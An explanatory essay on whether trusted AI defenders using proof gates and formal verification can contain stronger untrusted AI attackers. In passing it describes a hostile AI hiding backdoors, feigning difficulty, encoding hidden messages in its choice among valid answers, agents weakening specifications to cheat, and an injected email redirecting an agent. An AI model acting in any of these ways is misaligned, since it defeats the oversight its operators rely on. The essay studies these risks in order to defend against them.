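# Whether trusted AI defenders can keep proof-gated safety regimes ahead of untrusted AI attackers

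## What a proof-gated regime is, and what attackers and defenders do in it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a chip or another designed system meets a precise requirement. A *proof gate* is a device or program that lets an action through only if the action comes with a valid mathematical proof that it meets a stated rule. Some AI researchers want DNA synthesisers, data centres, drones and weapons to have such gates, with laws and industry standards to make sure that manufacturers install them. The gates, rules and institutions together make up a *proof-gated regime*, which is meant to limit what AI systems can do, including hostile and very capable ones.

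A proof-gated regime is attractive because nobody needs to understand or trust the AI that produces a proof. An AI cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. But somebody still has to write the rules and make sure that no other route leads to the results they forbid. Supporters expect trusted AI tools to do much of this work. Critics doubt that such tools can keep up once attackers have stronger ones.

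### Formal verification, and where its guarantee stops

Verification needs a *specification*, a formula in a fixed logic that states what must hold, and a *world model*, a formal description of what actions do. For a sorting program, the world model can be little more than the meaning of each instruction. For an AI agent that moves money or mixes chemicals, it has to cover things outside the computer, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *proof* is a chain of steps showing that the specification holds, given the world model. A *proof checker*, usually a small program, checks that each step follows the rules of logic.

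A proof can establish that a property holds for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The proof typically uses induction. If the property holds at the start and every possible step preserves it, then it holds for runs of any length.

The world model can be imprecise as long as it allows for everything that can really happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50, which is fine as long as the real temperature stays below 50. If a model omits something that can really happen, the proof covers a world slightly different from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the effect in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved relative to the model holds in reality with probability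 at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after a thousand steps.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) distinguishes two ways a verified system can go wrong. The first is that the code departs from its specification, which a proof rules out. A proof does not prevent the second, in which the specification departs from what people needed in the world and the computer correctly follows a bad rule.

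### Proof-carrying code

Verification becomes a gate when the party that wants to act must supply the proof. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied this idea to the everyday problem of running machine code sent by a stranger. A digital signature can show who wrote the code, but Necula noted that this is weak protection because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. His alternative is to require the sender to supply a proof that the code is safe to run.

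1. The *code consumer*, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that the program may perform and what must be true before each one. A read from memory, for instance, needs an address that the program has permission to read.
2. A fixed procedure goes through the program instruction by instruction and produces a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program keeps to the policy.
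3. The *code producer* finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
4. The consumer computes the formula afresh from the program that arrived, checks that the proof really proves that formula, and only then runs the program.

In step 4, the consumer's own machine computes afresh what must be proved, so a producer cannot substitute a proof of some easier theorem. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches and the program does not run, or the altered program is also safe.

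In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had already tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that select network messages inside the core of an operating system. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further checks. The consumer had to trust the checker and the safety policy, but not the filter's author.

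*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies proof-gating to AI agents. It places a program called the Airlock between an agent and its tools, and the agent must attach a proof to every tool call. In the paper's running example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip under a formal contract that caps commitments at 2,000 euros and allows the passport to go only to the designated consulate. The agent downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and it tries to comply. The Airlock uses the contract, the tool descriptions and what the agent can see to work out the statement the agent must prove. The statement is false, so no proof exists and the call does not run. The Airlock blocks the call without detecting that the email was an attack, but it depends on accurate tool descriptions, sound isolation of the agent and a contract with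 the right terms.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which the agent sends a short cryptographic certificate and the checker doesn't need to see all the private data behind it.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal

A proof gate inside one company's software limits that software. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wanted something much larger. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, extended proof-carrying code to machines and to the rules that govern machines, with three definitions that the later debate leans on:

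- *Provably compliant hardware* is physical hardware that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not run code lacking a proof of compliance.
- A *provable contract* is secure hardware that controls an action by checking compliance with a formal specification before the action happens. It generalises the "smart contracts" of blockchains to drones, robots and chemical synthesis.
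- A *provable meta-contract* constrains how people may create or change other provable contracts. It might fix a voting procedure for updates, or require every contract to obey local law.

Their path to safety has three steps. First, people use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge. Second, they use AI to turn those discoveries into proof-carrying code. Third, they set up a global industry standard for compliant hardware and operating systems, which run code only if it carries a proof that it meets specifications as strict as the risk requires. The first priorities are nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories and supply chains behind them.

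Tegmark and Omohundro expected the powerful code that people eventually deploy to be ordinary verified software rather than neural networks, which looked too messy inside to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still takes this approach under the name "vericoding", in which neural networks generate formally verified code and people deploy the code. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a looser arrangement, in which the neural network stays in use, uninterpreted, and the verifier checks its outputs. This is closer to the Airlock. Verification is easier because nobody has to prove anything about the network, but the specification has to rule out more, since the network may search for harmful outputs that technically comply.

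### A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences

DNA synthesisers build strands of DNA from a typed sequence, so someone with the sequence of a dangerous virus could use one to start making it. Suppose a biosafety board keeps a list L of approved sequences, and a manufacturer builds a synthesiser that makes only those.

The specification requires that, for every possible input and at every time, the machine releases a strand with sequence s only if s is on L. The world model describes what each command to the pumps and valves does to the growing strand. It also describes what an attacker can do. For example, an attacker can send any message over the network but can't open the case without setting off a sensor.

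The main proof is about the control software and uses induction. At the start there is no strand. Every command that adds a base leaves a strand that is the beginning of some sequence on L, and the release command works only when the strand matches a complete sequence on L. A hurried author would miss that the specification must also cover interrupted runs, which leave a partial strand in the machine. The software has to destroy that strand, or the claim fails.

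In daily use, the gate only checks the board's signature on the list and looks up the requested sequence. Any software update must include a proof that the new version still meets the specification. An untrusted AI could write both the update and its proof. A meta-contract governs changes to L and might require signatures from two of three boards.

The proof doesn't cover several risks. Synthesis chemistry sometimes drops a base, so a theorem about commands holds only approximately for the molecules produced. The proof takes L as given, and a careless or bribed board could approve something lethal. A customer could join several short approved strands into a long unapproved one in a laboratory, or buy a synthesiser without a gate. The proof also describes a design, and the machine in use may not match it. A sceptic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone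 knows "that the machine described by the proof is this machine", with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. The paper proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help but add more hardware to rely on.

A regime could demand far more than an approved list. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain named pathogens among the easy early cases. They also sketch a system that would reject any sequence usable for making pathogens or toxins and accept beneficial ones, which requires a world model that captures the relationship between molecular structure and disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the general scheme moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. That objection looks strong against a system that has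 to predict which sequences are harmful. The approved list mostly avoids it by keeping biology out of the proof, but the board must then judge the biology, and researchers with a new sequence have to wait for approval.

### The defenders' four jobs

Running such a regime takes four kinds of work, and AI could help with each to a very different degree.

*Checking proofs* means deciding whether each step of every submitted proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro point to MetaMath, a formal system for mathematics whose proof verifier takes 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write code and proofs but never the checker.

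*Producing proofs* means finding designs that meet a specification, along with arguments that they do. For the synthesiser, the design is the control software and the argument is a proof by induction. If proofs are slow or expensive to produce, useful machines sit idle or their owners push for an exemption from the gate.

Writing specifications includes writing both the rules and the world models behind them. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep this job, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which a person checks the short, readable statement at one end of an argument and a formal system checks the long mechanical part. This works well when the statement is "s is on L", but a statement about disease or harm may be neither short nor readable.

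*Finding and closing enforcement gaps* means looking for every ungated route to a forbidden result and blocking it. The route may be a software flaw, an ungated machine, a missing rule, or a physical signal such as heat or timing that leaks a secret key. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that erase a device's cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggests demonstrating that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into an unsafe state. Such a demonstration would not cover attacks that nobody thought to include in the specification, so defenders would still need to look for them.

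### What "trusted" means

The word has two senses in this debate, and they pull in different directions.

Security engineers call a component trusted when the guarantee fails if the component fails, and all such components together form the *trusted base*. The label doesn't imply that a component deserves trust, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for Philipp's set of verified checkers, and Philipp assumed that any agent might cheat, for instance by weakening a specification until it was trivial or by slipping in an unproved assumption. Philipp relies on the proofs only because they pass separate verification tools. Everything those tools can't check goes on a published list of things still trusted, which includes AI-written file-reading programs that have been tested but not reviewed by a human.

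The other sense applies to an AI system as a whole. A *trusted AI* is one whose work defenders will use without a separate proof, often because the AI is weak, narrow or well understood. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a candidate, a theorem-proving system that learns only mathematics and computer science and can act only by adding to a library of formal facts. An *untrusted AI* may be working against the defenders, so they accept its output only when they can check it.

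Defenders can therefore accept proofs from an untrusted system, but they can't accept its specifications in the same way, because no proof shows that a formula expresses what people meant. Philipp's tools stop agents from altering a specification after review, but Philipp says that a wrong specification can pass review and stay wrong. Defenders have to rely on their own judgement, or that of AI they trust, to decide whether a specification is right.

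### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attackers are *people using AI that is less capable than the defenders' best*. Goldhaber and Omohundro expected powerful models with downloadable weights to keep spreading to anyone who wants them, including criminals and terrorists. In principle, defenders can counter these attackers by first using their better AI to find and repair flaws in their own gates. How well this works depends on the defenders' *head start*, the time they have before attackers of a given strength begin, and on how quickly owners of the affected machines install the repairs.

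*People using AI as strong as the defenders' best* might work for a rival state or company, or might have stolen a copy of the defenders' own model. Defenders have no advantage in skill over them, but they still have the designs, choose where to put gates, and may have started earlier. The attackers can concentrate on whichever gap looks easiest.

The hardest case is a frontier system that is untrusted and stronger than any AI the defenders trust. Its developers may not know whether it is working against them. They will probably still want to use it, because it writes the best proofs available and they can check those proofs. To write specifications and search for gaps, they must either rely on weaker AI and human experts or take advice from the system they are trying to contain. If that system helped design the gates, it also has detailed information about them.

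A sound proof check works equally well against all these attackers, because a false statement has no proof, no matter who looks for one. The differences between attackers matter in the rest of the defenders' work. Even *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, limits how capable the AI systems it covers can be. They may be too dangerous to interact with directly, because they could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but they cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do that could use physics that no world model contains.

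## The case that a weaker trusted side can stay ahead

Supporters of proof-gated regimes accept that attackers may have stronger AI than any the defenders trust, but they think strength matters much less here than in most contests. Nobody can prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes very little skill. Defenders can therefore use the strongest AI available, without trusting it, to replace vulnerable software and hardware with versions that provably lack whole classes of flaw. Even a stronger attacker will then find no flaws of those classes in the replaced components. Tegmark, Omohundro, Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research funder ARIA, have each argued for parts of this case.

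### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and with 20 choices for each symbol there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100. Very few of them, if any, prove a given statement. The prover has to find one, while the checker only has to read the string it receives. In the 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares the proof to a needle in a haystack, which is easy to recognise once found. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that MetaMath's verifier runs in linear time, so a proof that is twice as long takes twice as long to check. But doubling the length squares the number of strings to search.

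Intelligence helps enormously with proving true statements because it lets a prover avoid searching blindly. If each symbol has two possible values, a proof of 100 symbols is one of about 10³⁰ strings. A prover that can guess a halfway statement and prove each half separately has to search only two sets of about 10¹⁵ strings. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to find such halfway statements much as human mathematicians do.

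If the axioms are true, even a cleverer prover can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, because the rules of logic lead only from true statements to true statements. It might still find a flaw in the checker. Other kinds of evidence are easier to fake. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a capable adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, so an inspector who relies on test reports might approve a dangerous machine.

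Some useful proofs come as a single mathematical object, which a checker can test without following a long argument. For example, to show that a power grid always recovers from disturbances, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state of the grid a score that is zero when the grid is stable and positive otherwise. If the score falls by at least 10% at every step, then after 44 steps it is below 1% of its starting value, whatever the disturbance was. The checker only has to confirm the 10% fall for a single step from each possible state. Finding the function can be so hard that engineers train a neural network to do it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, Nora Ammann wants to leave this kind of search to AI while "the checker stays small and trusted".

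### Borrowing the stronger AI

Defenders don't have to find the proofs themselves or trust the AI that finds them. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's rule, AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker", so even a hostile AI can do this work.

A firewall, a program that decides which network traffic may enter a system, shows how this would work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, named a formally verified firewall as a leading candidate for its first demonstration, because power grids and air traffic control now send data over the open internet. If the defenders' trusted AI is much too weak to write one, engineers can write a specification, for instance that no message reaches the grid's controls unless an authorised device sent it. They give the specification to the strongest AI they can get, which may be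 hostile, and it returns a program and a proof.

If the proof passes, the defenders have a firewall that they could not have written, and the proved property holds whatever the AI's motives. If the AI has hidden a backdoor that lets unauthorised messages through, the statement is false and the proof fails. The AI may also refuse, or pretend that the problem is too hard. That delays the defenders, but they can give the same problem to a rival system, because they need only one valid proof, from any source.

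A large capability gap can help the defenders with this part. A stronger untrusted AI can give them more verified software without requiring a more sophisticated checker. ARIA has already acted on a version of this reasoning. It had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for its programme, but frontier models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he concluded that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The agency moved the money into tools for producing and checking formal work. Ammann describes one such tool, a shared database that can reject any theorem without a valid proof, so many AI agents could add to it at once without anyone vetting them.

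Tegmark hopes to extract knowledge as well as proofs from neural networks. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence, noting that people can write some of what they know as code while cats can't. If so, the strongest systems would also be the easiest to replace with verified programs. The evidence is thin so far. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described training a small network to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, and most tasks people want advanced AI to do have neither.

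Tegmark and Omohundro also noted that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge in code, and by then it may be too late to start building defences. They suggest having a second AI study the first one's internal workings instead. This could start earlier, but it depends on progress in understanding neural networks.

Even a correct answer can give a hostile AI some influence. If 1,024 programs would pass the check, the AI can encode ten bits in its choice among them, perhaps as a message to another system. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes asking for a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. This works for a problem with a single correct answer, but almost any software specification allows many programs. In those cases, Ammann would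 instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

The more serious danger is that a hostile AI can do anything the specification doesn't forbid. The firewall specification above doesn't cover outgoing messages, so a program that leaks the grid's passwords could still pass. Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The plan also says that how much help defenders can get still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), Omohundro adds that the hardware that checks and uses the results must be secure, even if the hardware that produced them is not.

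### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that defenders have no real alternative to proof. They start from the *completeness theorem*, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". It says that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies some axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement can't be proved from the axioms, it is false in some structure that satisfies them.

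They apply this to computers, arguing that even the largest has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find the violation, and a malicious one will exploit it. Humanity therefore needs technology with a safety proof, not just a good record in testing.

Their conclusion is right for one fixed machine with finite memory and a complete description, and it can be shown without Gödel's theorems. You can list every state the machine can reach from its initial state. If the machine is safe, the list contains no forbidden state and is itself a proof of safety. Otherwise, the list contains a forbidden state, and the route to that state is an attack.

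The conclusion can fail for programs with unlimited memory. A program could search every possible proof in some formal system for a contradiction, and unlock a door if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the door stays locked for ever. But Gödel's later *incompleteness* theorems imply that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the door stays locked, even though there is no attack. The completeness theorem still holds, because the claim that the door stays locked is false in some strange structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure doesn't describe anything the program could really do.

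Real computers have limited memory, so this example doesn't refute Tegmark and Omohundro. But a similar limit applies when engineers want one proof to cover machines or networks of every size, as they often do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to AI safety. The theorem implies that no proof system can prove every first-order statement that is true of all finite structures while proving no false ones. A design could therefore be safe at every finite size without a single proof that covers all sizes.

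Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this and related theorems that no algorithm can reliably certify the safety of a truly general AI. But a proof gate doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, because it rejects everything that arrives without a valid proof, including some safe programs. The theorems therefore limit how useful a gate can be without providing a way to get an unsafe program past it.

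Three practical problems do more to weaken the completeness argument.

- **The proof is about a formal model.** Omohundro describes "Row Hammer" attacks, in which a program reads computer memory in a pattern that flips bits it never wrote to. A proof about the chip's digital design can correctly show that a program never changes protected data, and the program can still change them on the real chip. Omohundro wants AI to write code that provably avoids the dangerous patterns, but somebody has to discover the patterns and put them in the model. The error can also go the other way. In the earlier model that says only that a temperature is below 50, a safety property may fail at 49, although the real temperature never passes 30. In that case the missing proof doesn't point to any real attack.

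- **The shortest proof may be too long to use.** One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so nobody can list them all. A clever proof may cover them in a page, but nothing guarantees that one exists. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking the safety of a fixed finite system is "PSPACE-hard" in the worst case. Roughly, it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. A checker that runs in linear time is no help if the proof itself is astronomically long.

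- **Attackers may be unable to find a violation that exists.** The DNA synthesiser in the previous section accepts a list of sequences if the biosafety board has signed it. Strictly speaking, someone could forge the signature by guessing the board's secret key. If the key has 128 unknown bits, an attacker who tries a billion billion keys a second needs about ten trillion years to try them all. So the synthesiser has a possible violation, and the defenders can reasonably live with it unless somebody finds a mathematical shortcut.

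The last problem is somewhat awkward for the argument because Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal relies heavily on cryptography. Their regime depends on attacks that are possible in principle taking too long in practice, so they can't assume that a powerful AI will find every possible violation.

They have a better answer on the length of proofs. Good programmers, they say, always have an argument for why their code is correct, and they usually divide a large program into parts that they can reason about separately. Omohundro reports that a formal text is typically 4 to 10 times as long as the informal one it translates, so the formal version of an engineer's argument should be manageable if the argument is correct. This is a good reason to expect short proofs for new systems designed with verification in mind, but a much weaker one for old software that grew over decades, because nobody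 may ever have had a complete argument that it was correct.

Omohundro also makes a more modest claim that doesn't depend on Gödel. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, the 2024 essay with Goldhaber, Omohundro says that systems built without security proofs will *likely* have flaws and that powerful AI will likely find them. Recent experience supports this prediction.

### Why verification might favour the defence

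*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, SoTA Letters, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003 and another that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. A short script prompted the model to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that the attack worked, with a little guidance from experts.

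Ammann thinks defenders should use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, but judges that better bug-finding AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, and that defenders have extra work. They have to install each repair on old systems, often ones that can't stop running, and attackers can use the flaw until the repair is installed. An attacker may also need only one flaw that the defenders miss. If a large system has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding and fixing each one in time, the probability that they get all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

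A proof can cover all 1,000 flaws at once if they belong to a class that the specification excludes. For example, a proof that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory rules out every flaw of that type, including those nobody has noticed. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that verified software could let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

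I think of this as the strongest part of the case for a weaker side.

When both sides hunt for bugs, the side that is slower or less capable will lose. Defenders who instead prove that a class of bugs is absent need only enough skill to complete the proof, and they can get that skill from others. An attacker who is ten times more capable the following year will still find no bugs in that class.

Some practical evidence suggests this can work. Between 2012 and 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that expert teams of attackers could not break it. However, those attackers were people, and the verified components were small compared with the software that runs a bank or a power company.

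Defenders could gain a lot before they have verified everything. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect each addition to what they call the "formally safe zone" to make an AI takeover harder. Some components also matter much more than others. Ammann notes that hardening one operating system, browser or compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) protects thousands of systems that depend on it.

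In the SoTA Letters piece, Ammann also concedes that formal methods are still used mainly by specialists. Verification rules out a particular class of flaws in a particular component, but attackers can still target whatever the proofs leave out.

### The race, and the 2024 scenario

The argument also depends on who moves first, because replacing vulnerable systems takes time. Omohundro has described a race between AI for safety and AI for unsafe capabilities. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro acknowledges that the advances that help defenders also help attackers. The paper cites a review that expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, although a coordinated effort could later shift the advantage to defenders.

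Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 essay describes how the defenders might win. In its scenario, groups that see the potential of provably safe technology fine-tune Llama 4, which was then a forthcoming open model from Meta, to produce verified software and hardware in 2025. The model spreads widely, and organisations feed it their existing code and documents. It turns these into formal specifications and returns fast replacements with proofs that they are correct and secure. The world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". Chipmakers use the model to design secure chips, governments sign treaties that hardware enforces, and manufacturers change GPUs so that they run only constrained AI models.

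This did not happen on that schedule. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. The essay's forecast about mathematics was much more accurate. It reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years, and AI has since improved at proving theorems very quickly. AI's mathematical ability was therefore not the obstacle. One commenter on the essay had worried less about automation than about changing programmers' habits and upgrading existing infrastructure, especially physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the biggest unknown, and suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters.

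The same discussion includes a bet on the physical side of the vision, specifically the essay's proposal to design a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody produces a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, or if experts pick the lock by the end of 2027. The supporter later put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the first six months.

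ARIA's current effort is much smaller than the 2024 scenario. In 2026 it offered £20 million to teams that use AI to verify critical software. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and in each one an independent group attacks what they have built.

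## The case that stronger untrusted systems will get ahead

Critics of proof-gated regimes generally accept that no AI, however capable, can prove a false statement. They expect a stronger AI to win by other means, such as exploiting something the world model leaves out or reaching a forbidden result without going through a gate. The most detailed critiques are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds don't oppose formal verification, but they think its supporters promise too much.

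### Guarantees about a model

Dickson argues that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. Dickson's main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures from bugs, but they proved nothing about the physical landing, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of that risk, so perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

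Many AI threats look harder to model than a landing. Dickson says the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced such simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they collected 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

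Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a safety rule often doesn't need a precise prediction. Omohundro gave a simple example in the discussion of Dickson's essay. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring has constant total energy. If the spring has stiffness k and the weight has energy E, the weight can never be more than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the limit is 10 centimetres, and finding it doesn't require simulating the motion.

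Ammann suggests a similar shortcut for viruses. A virus has to enter human cells to infect people, so defenders could model each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it would let the virus in. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells display 3,000, defenders would need 30,000 small simulations, none of which involves a whole body. The method would also reject some helpful gene therapies, a drawback that Ammann accepts.

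This is a good answer to Dickson's claim about simulating bodies, but it is safe only if the model includes every way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to cells by binding to a sugar called sialic acid. If the model's builders included the surface proteins but left out the sugars attached to them, a flu virus could pass the check. The method also wouldn't stop someone from making a toxin or a virus that kills crops.

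Conservative models can also become too loose to be useful. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 essay *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro explains how this happens in interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each number must lie. If x is between 0 and 1, the simplest method gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, although the answer is always 0. Long calculations can compound such errors. If the range doubles at every step, an uncertainty of a thousandth of a degree exceeds 1,000 degrees after 20 steps. Omohundro expects advanced provers to get much tighter bounds by splitting the range into smaller pieces and tracking how quantities depend on each other. Another commenter replied that tracking every dependence takes exponential time.

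One way to limit this problem is to verify only a few steps ahead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a system with two controllers, an advanced AI and a simple, conservative backup. Before the AI acts, the system checks that the backup could still restore safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. A monitor also compares the model's predictions with what happens, and switches to a more cautious policy when they differ. In a comment on the piece, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

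That point about the word "guarantee" seems right, but it doesn't count against the design. The proof holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor is there for when it isn't. A more serious limit is that the design needs a safe state to return to. Operators can shut down part of a power grid, for example, but a backup controller has no way to recall a virus that has already left the laboratory.

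### Help that arrives too late

Dickson expects AI to become good at proofs, but thinks building models and specifications is harder. Human experts have already put something like millions of hours into the relevant physics and biology. An AI as good as a human expert would add more such hours, which might not be enough. Dickson concludes that major help will come only from superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans), if it comes at all, and that by then the regime would be too late.

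Ammann replies that defenders need only a modelling assistant, comparable to the AI tools programmers already use. The assistant would suggest parts of a model, propose edits and look for consequences that would surprise the author. Human experts would still write and review the model, because an AI that did it alone could introduce errors, by accident or on purpose.

Roughly as Dickson predicted, AI has so far made much more progress on proofs than on specifications. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, but people should take special care before letting AI write both the specifications and the proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning.

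But Dickson's argument from expert hours is weaker than it looks. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each working at the speed of one person, would put in a million hours in just over four days. They wouldn't replace slow laboratory experiments, but they could do much of the reading, formalising and cross-checking. It matters more whether defenders can rely on what the copies write. If they are copies of an untrusted system, someone has to review a million hours of modelling for deliberate omissions.

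### Moving the difficulty

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, and therefore recommends that researchers do *threat modelling* directly. They would list their worries and argue, for each one, why it would or wouldn't happen.

Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people examine and correct them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the same case more generally, arguing that a proof gets its meaning from its assumptions and limits. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less hopeful. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, it argues that proving a superintelligence will behave well is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works.

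Clearly stated assumptions are easier to review, but they may still fail against an attacker. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro pointed out that engineers have rules that reliably produce safe bridges, and that an AI could prove its design followed those rules if people wrote them in a formal language. Another commenter replied that a malicious designer could easily follow every rule and still produce a bridge that collapses, because the rules are meant for people trying to build a good bridge. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers.

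This is a problem for the plan to borrow a stronger AI's designs, because the weaker side can read all its assumptions and find them reasonable while the stronger system works out which one fails.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters shift their claims. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for things like power grids and supply chains, but says it is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome the better software security that the approach might bring, but doesn't consider it "really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a state could steal a powerful model and use it against its developers'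 plans, however well they aligned it.

### Harmless to every other system

Another objection in the Dickson discussion applies even when everything involved is software. The commenter who made it supports proof-carrying code and accepts that a program can come with a proof that it never overflows its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. With better techniques, programmers could prove that a program always behaves exactly as they intended, whatever anyone sends it.

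Now suppose the program uses the internet, and a server somewhere is running the database MySQL 5.1.32. The server has a bug that nobody knows about, triggered by a certain sequence of ordinary requests. How could anyone prove that the program will never send that sequence?

The two kinds of claim have different forms:

- The program behaves as intended if, *for every input*, its response is one that the specification allows.
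- The program is harmless to others if, *for every system it might ever interact with* and every sequence of messages between them, that system stays out of harmful states.

Defenders need a description of their own program to prove the first claim, and to prove the second they also need an accurate description of every other system, including its undiscovered bugs. They could avoid this requirement by forbidding the program to affect anything, but then it would be useless. The commenter thinks DNA is a much harder case of the same problem, because a proof that a sequence is harmless would have to cover everything it might do in a living body.

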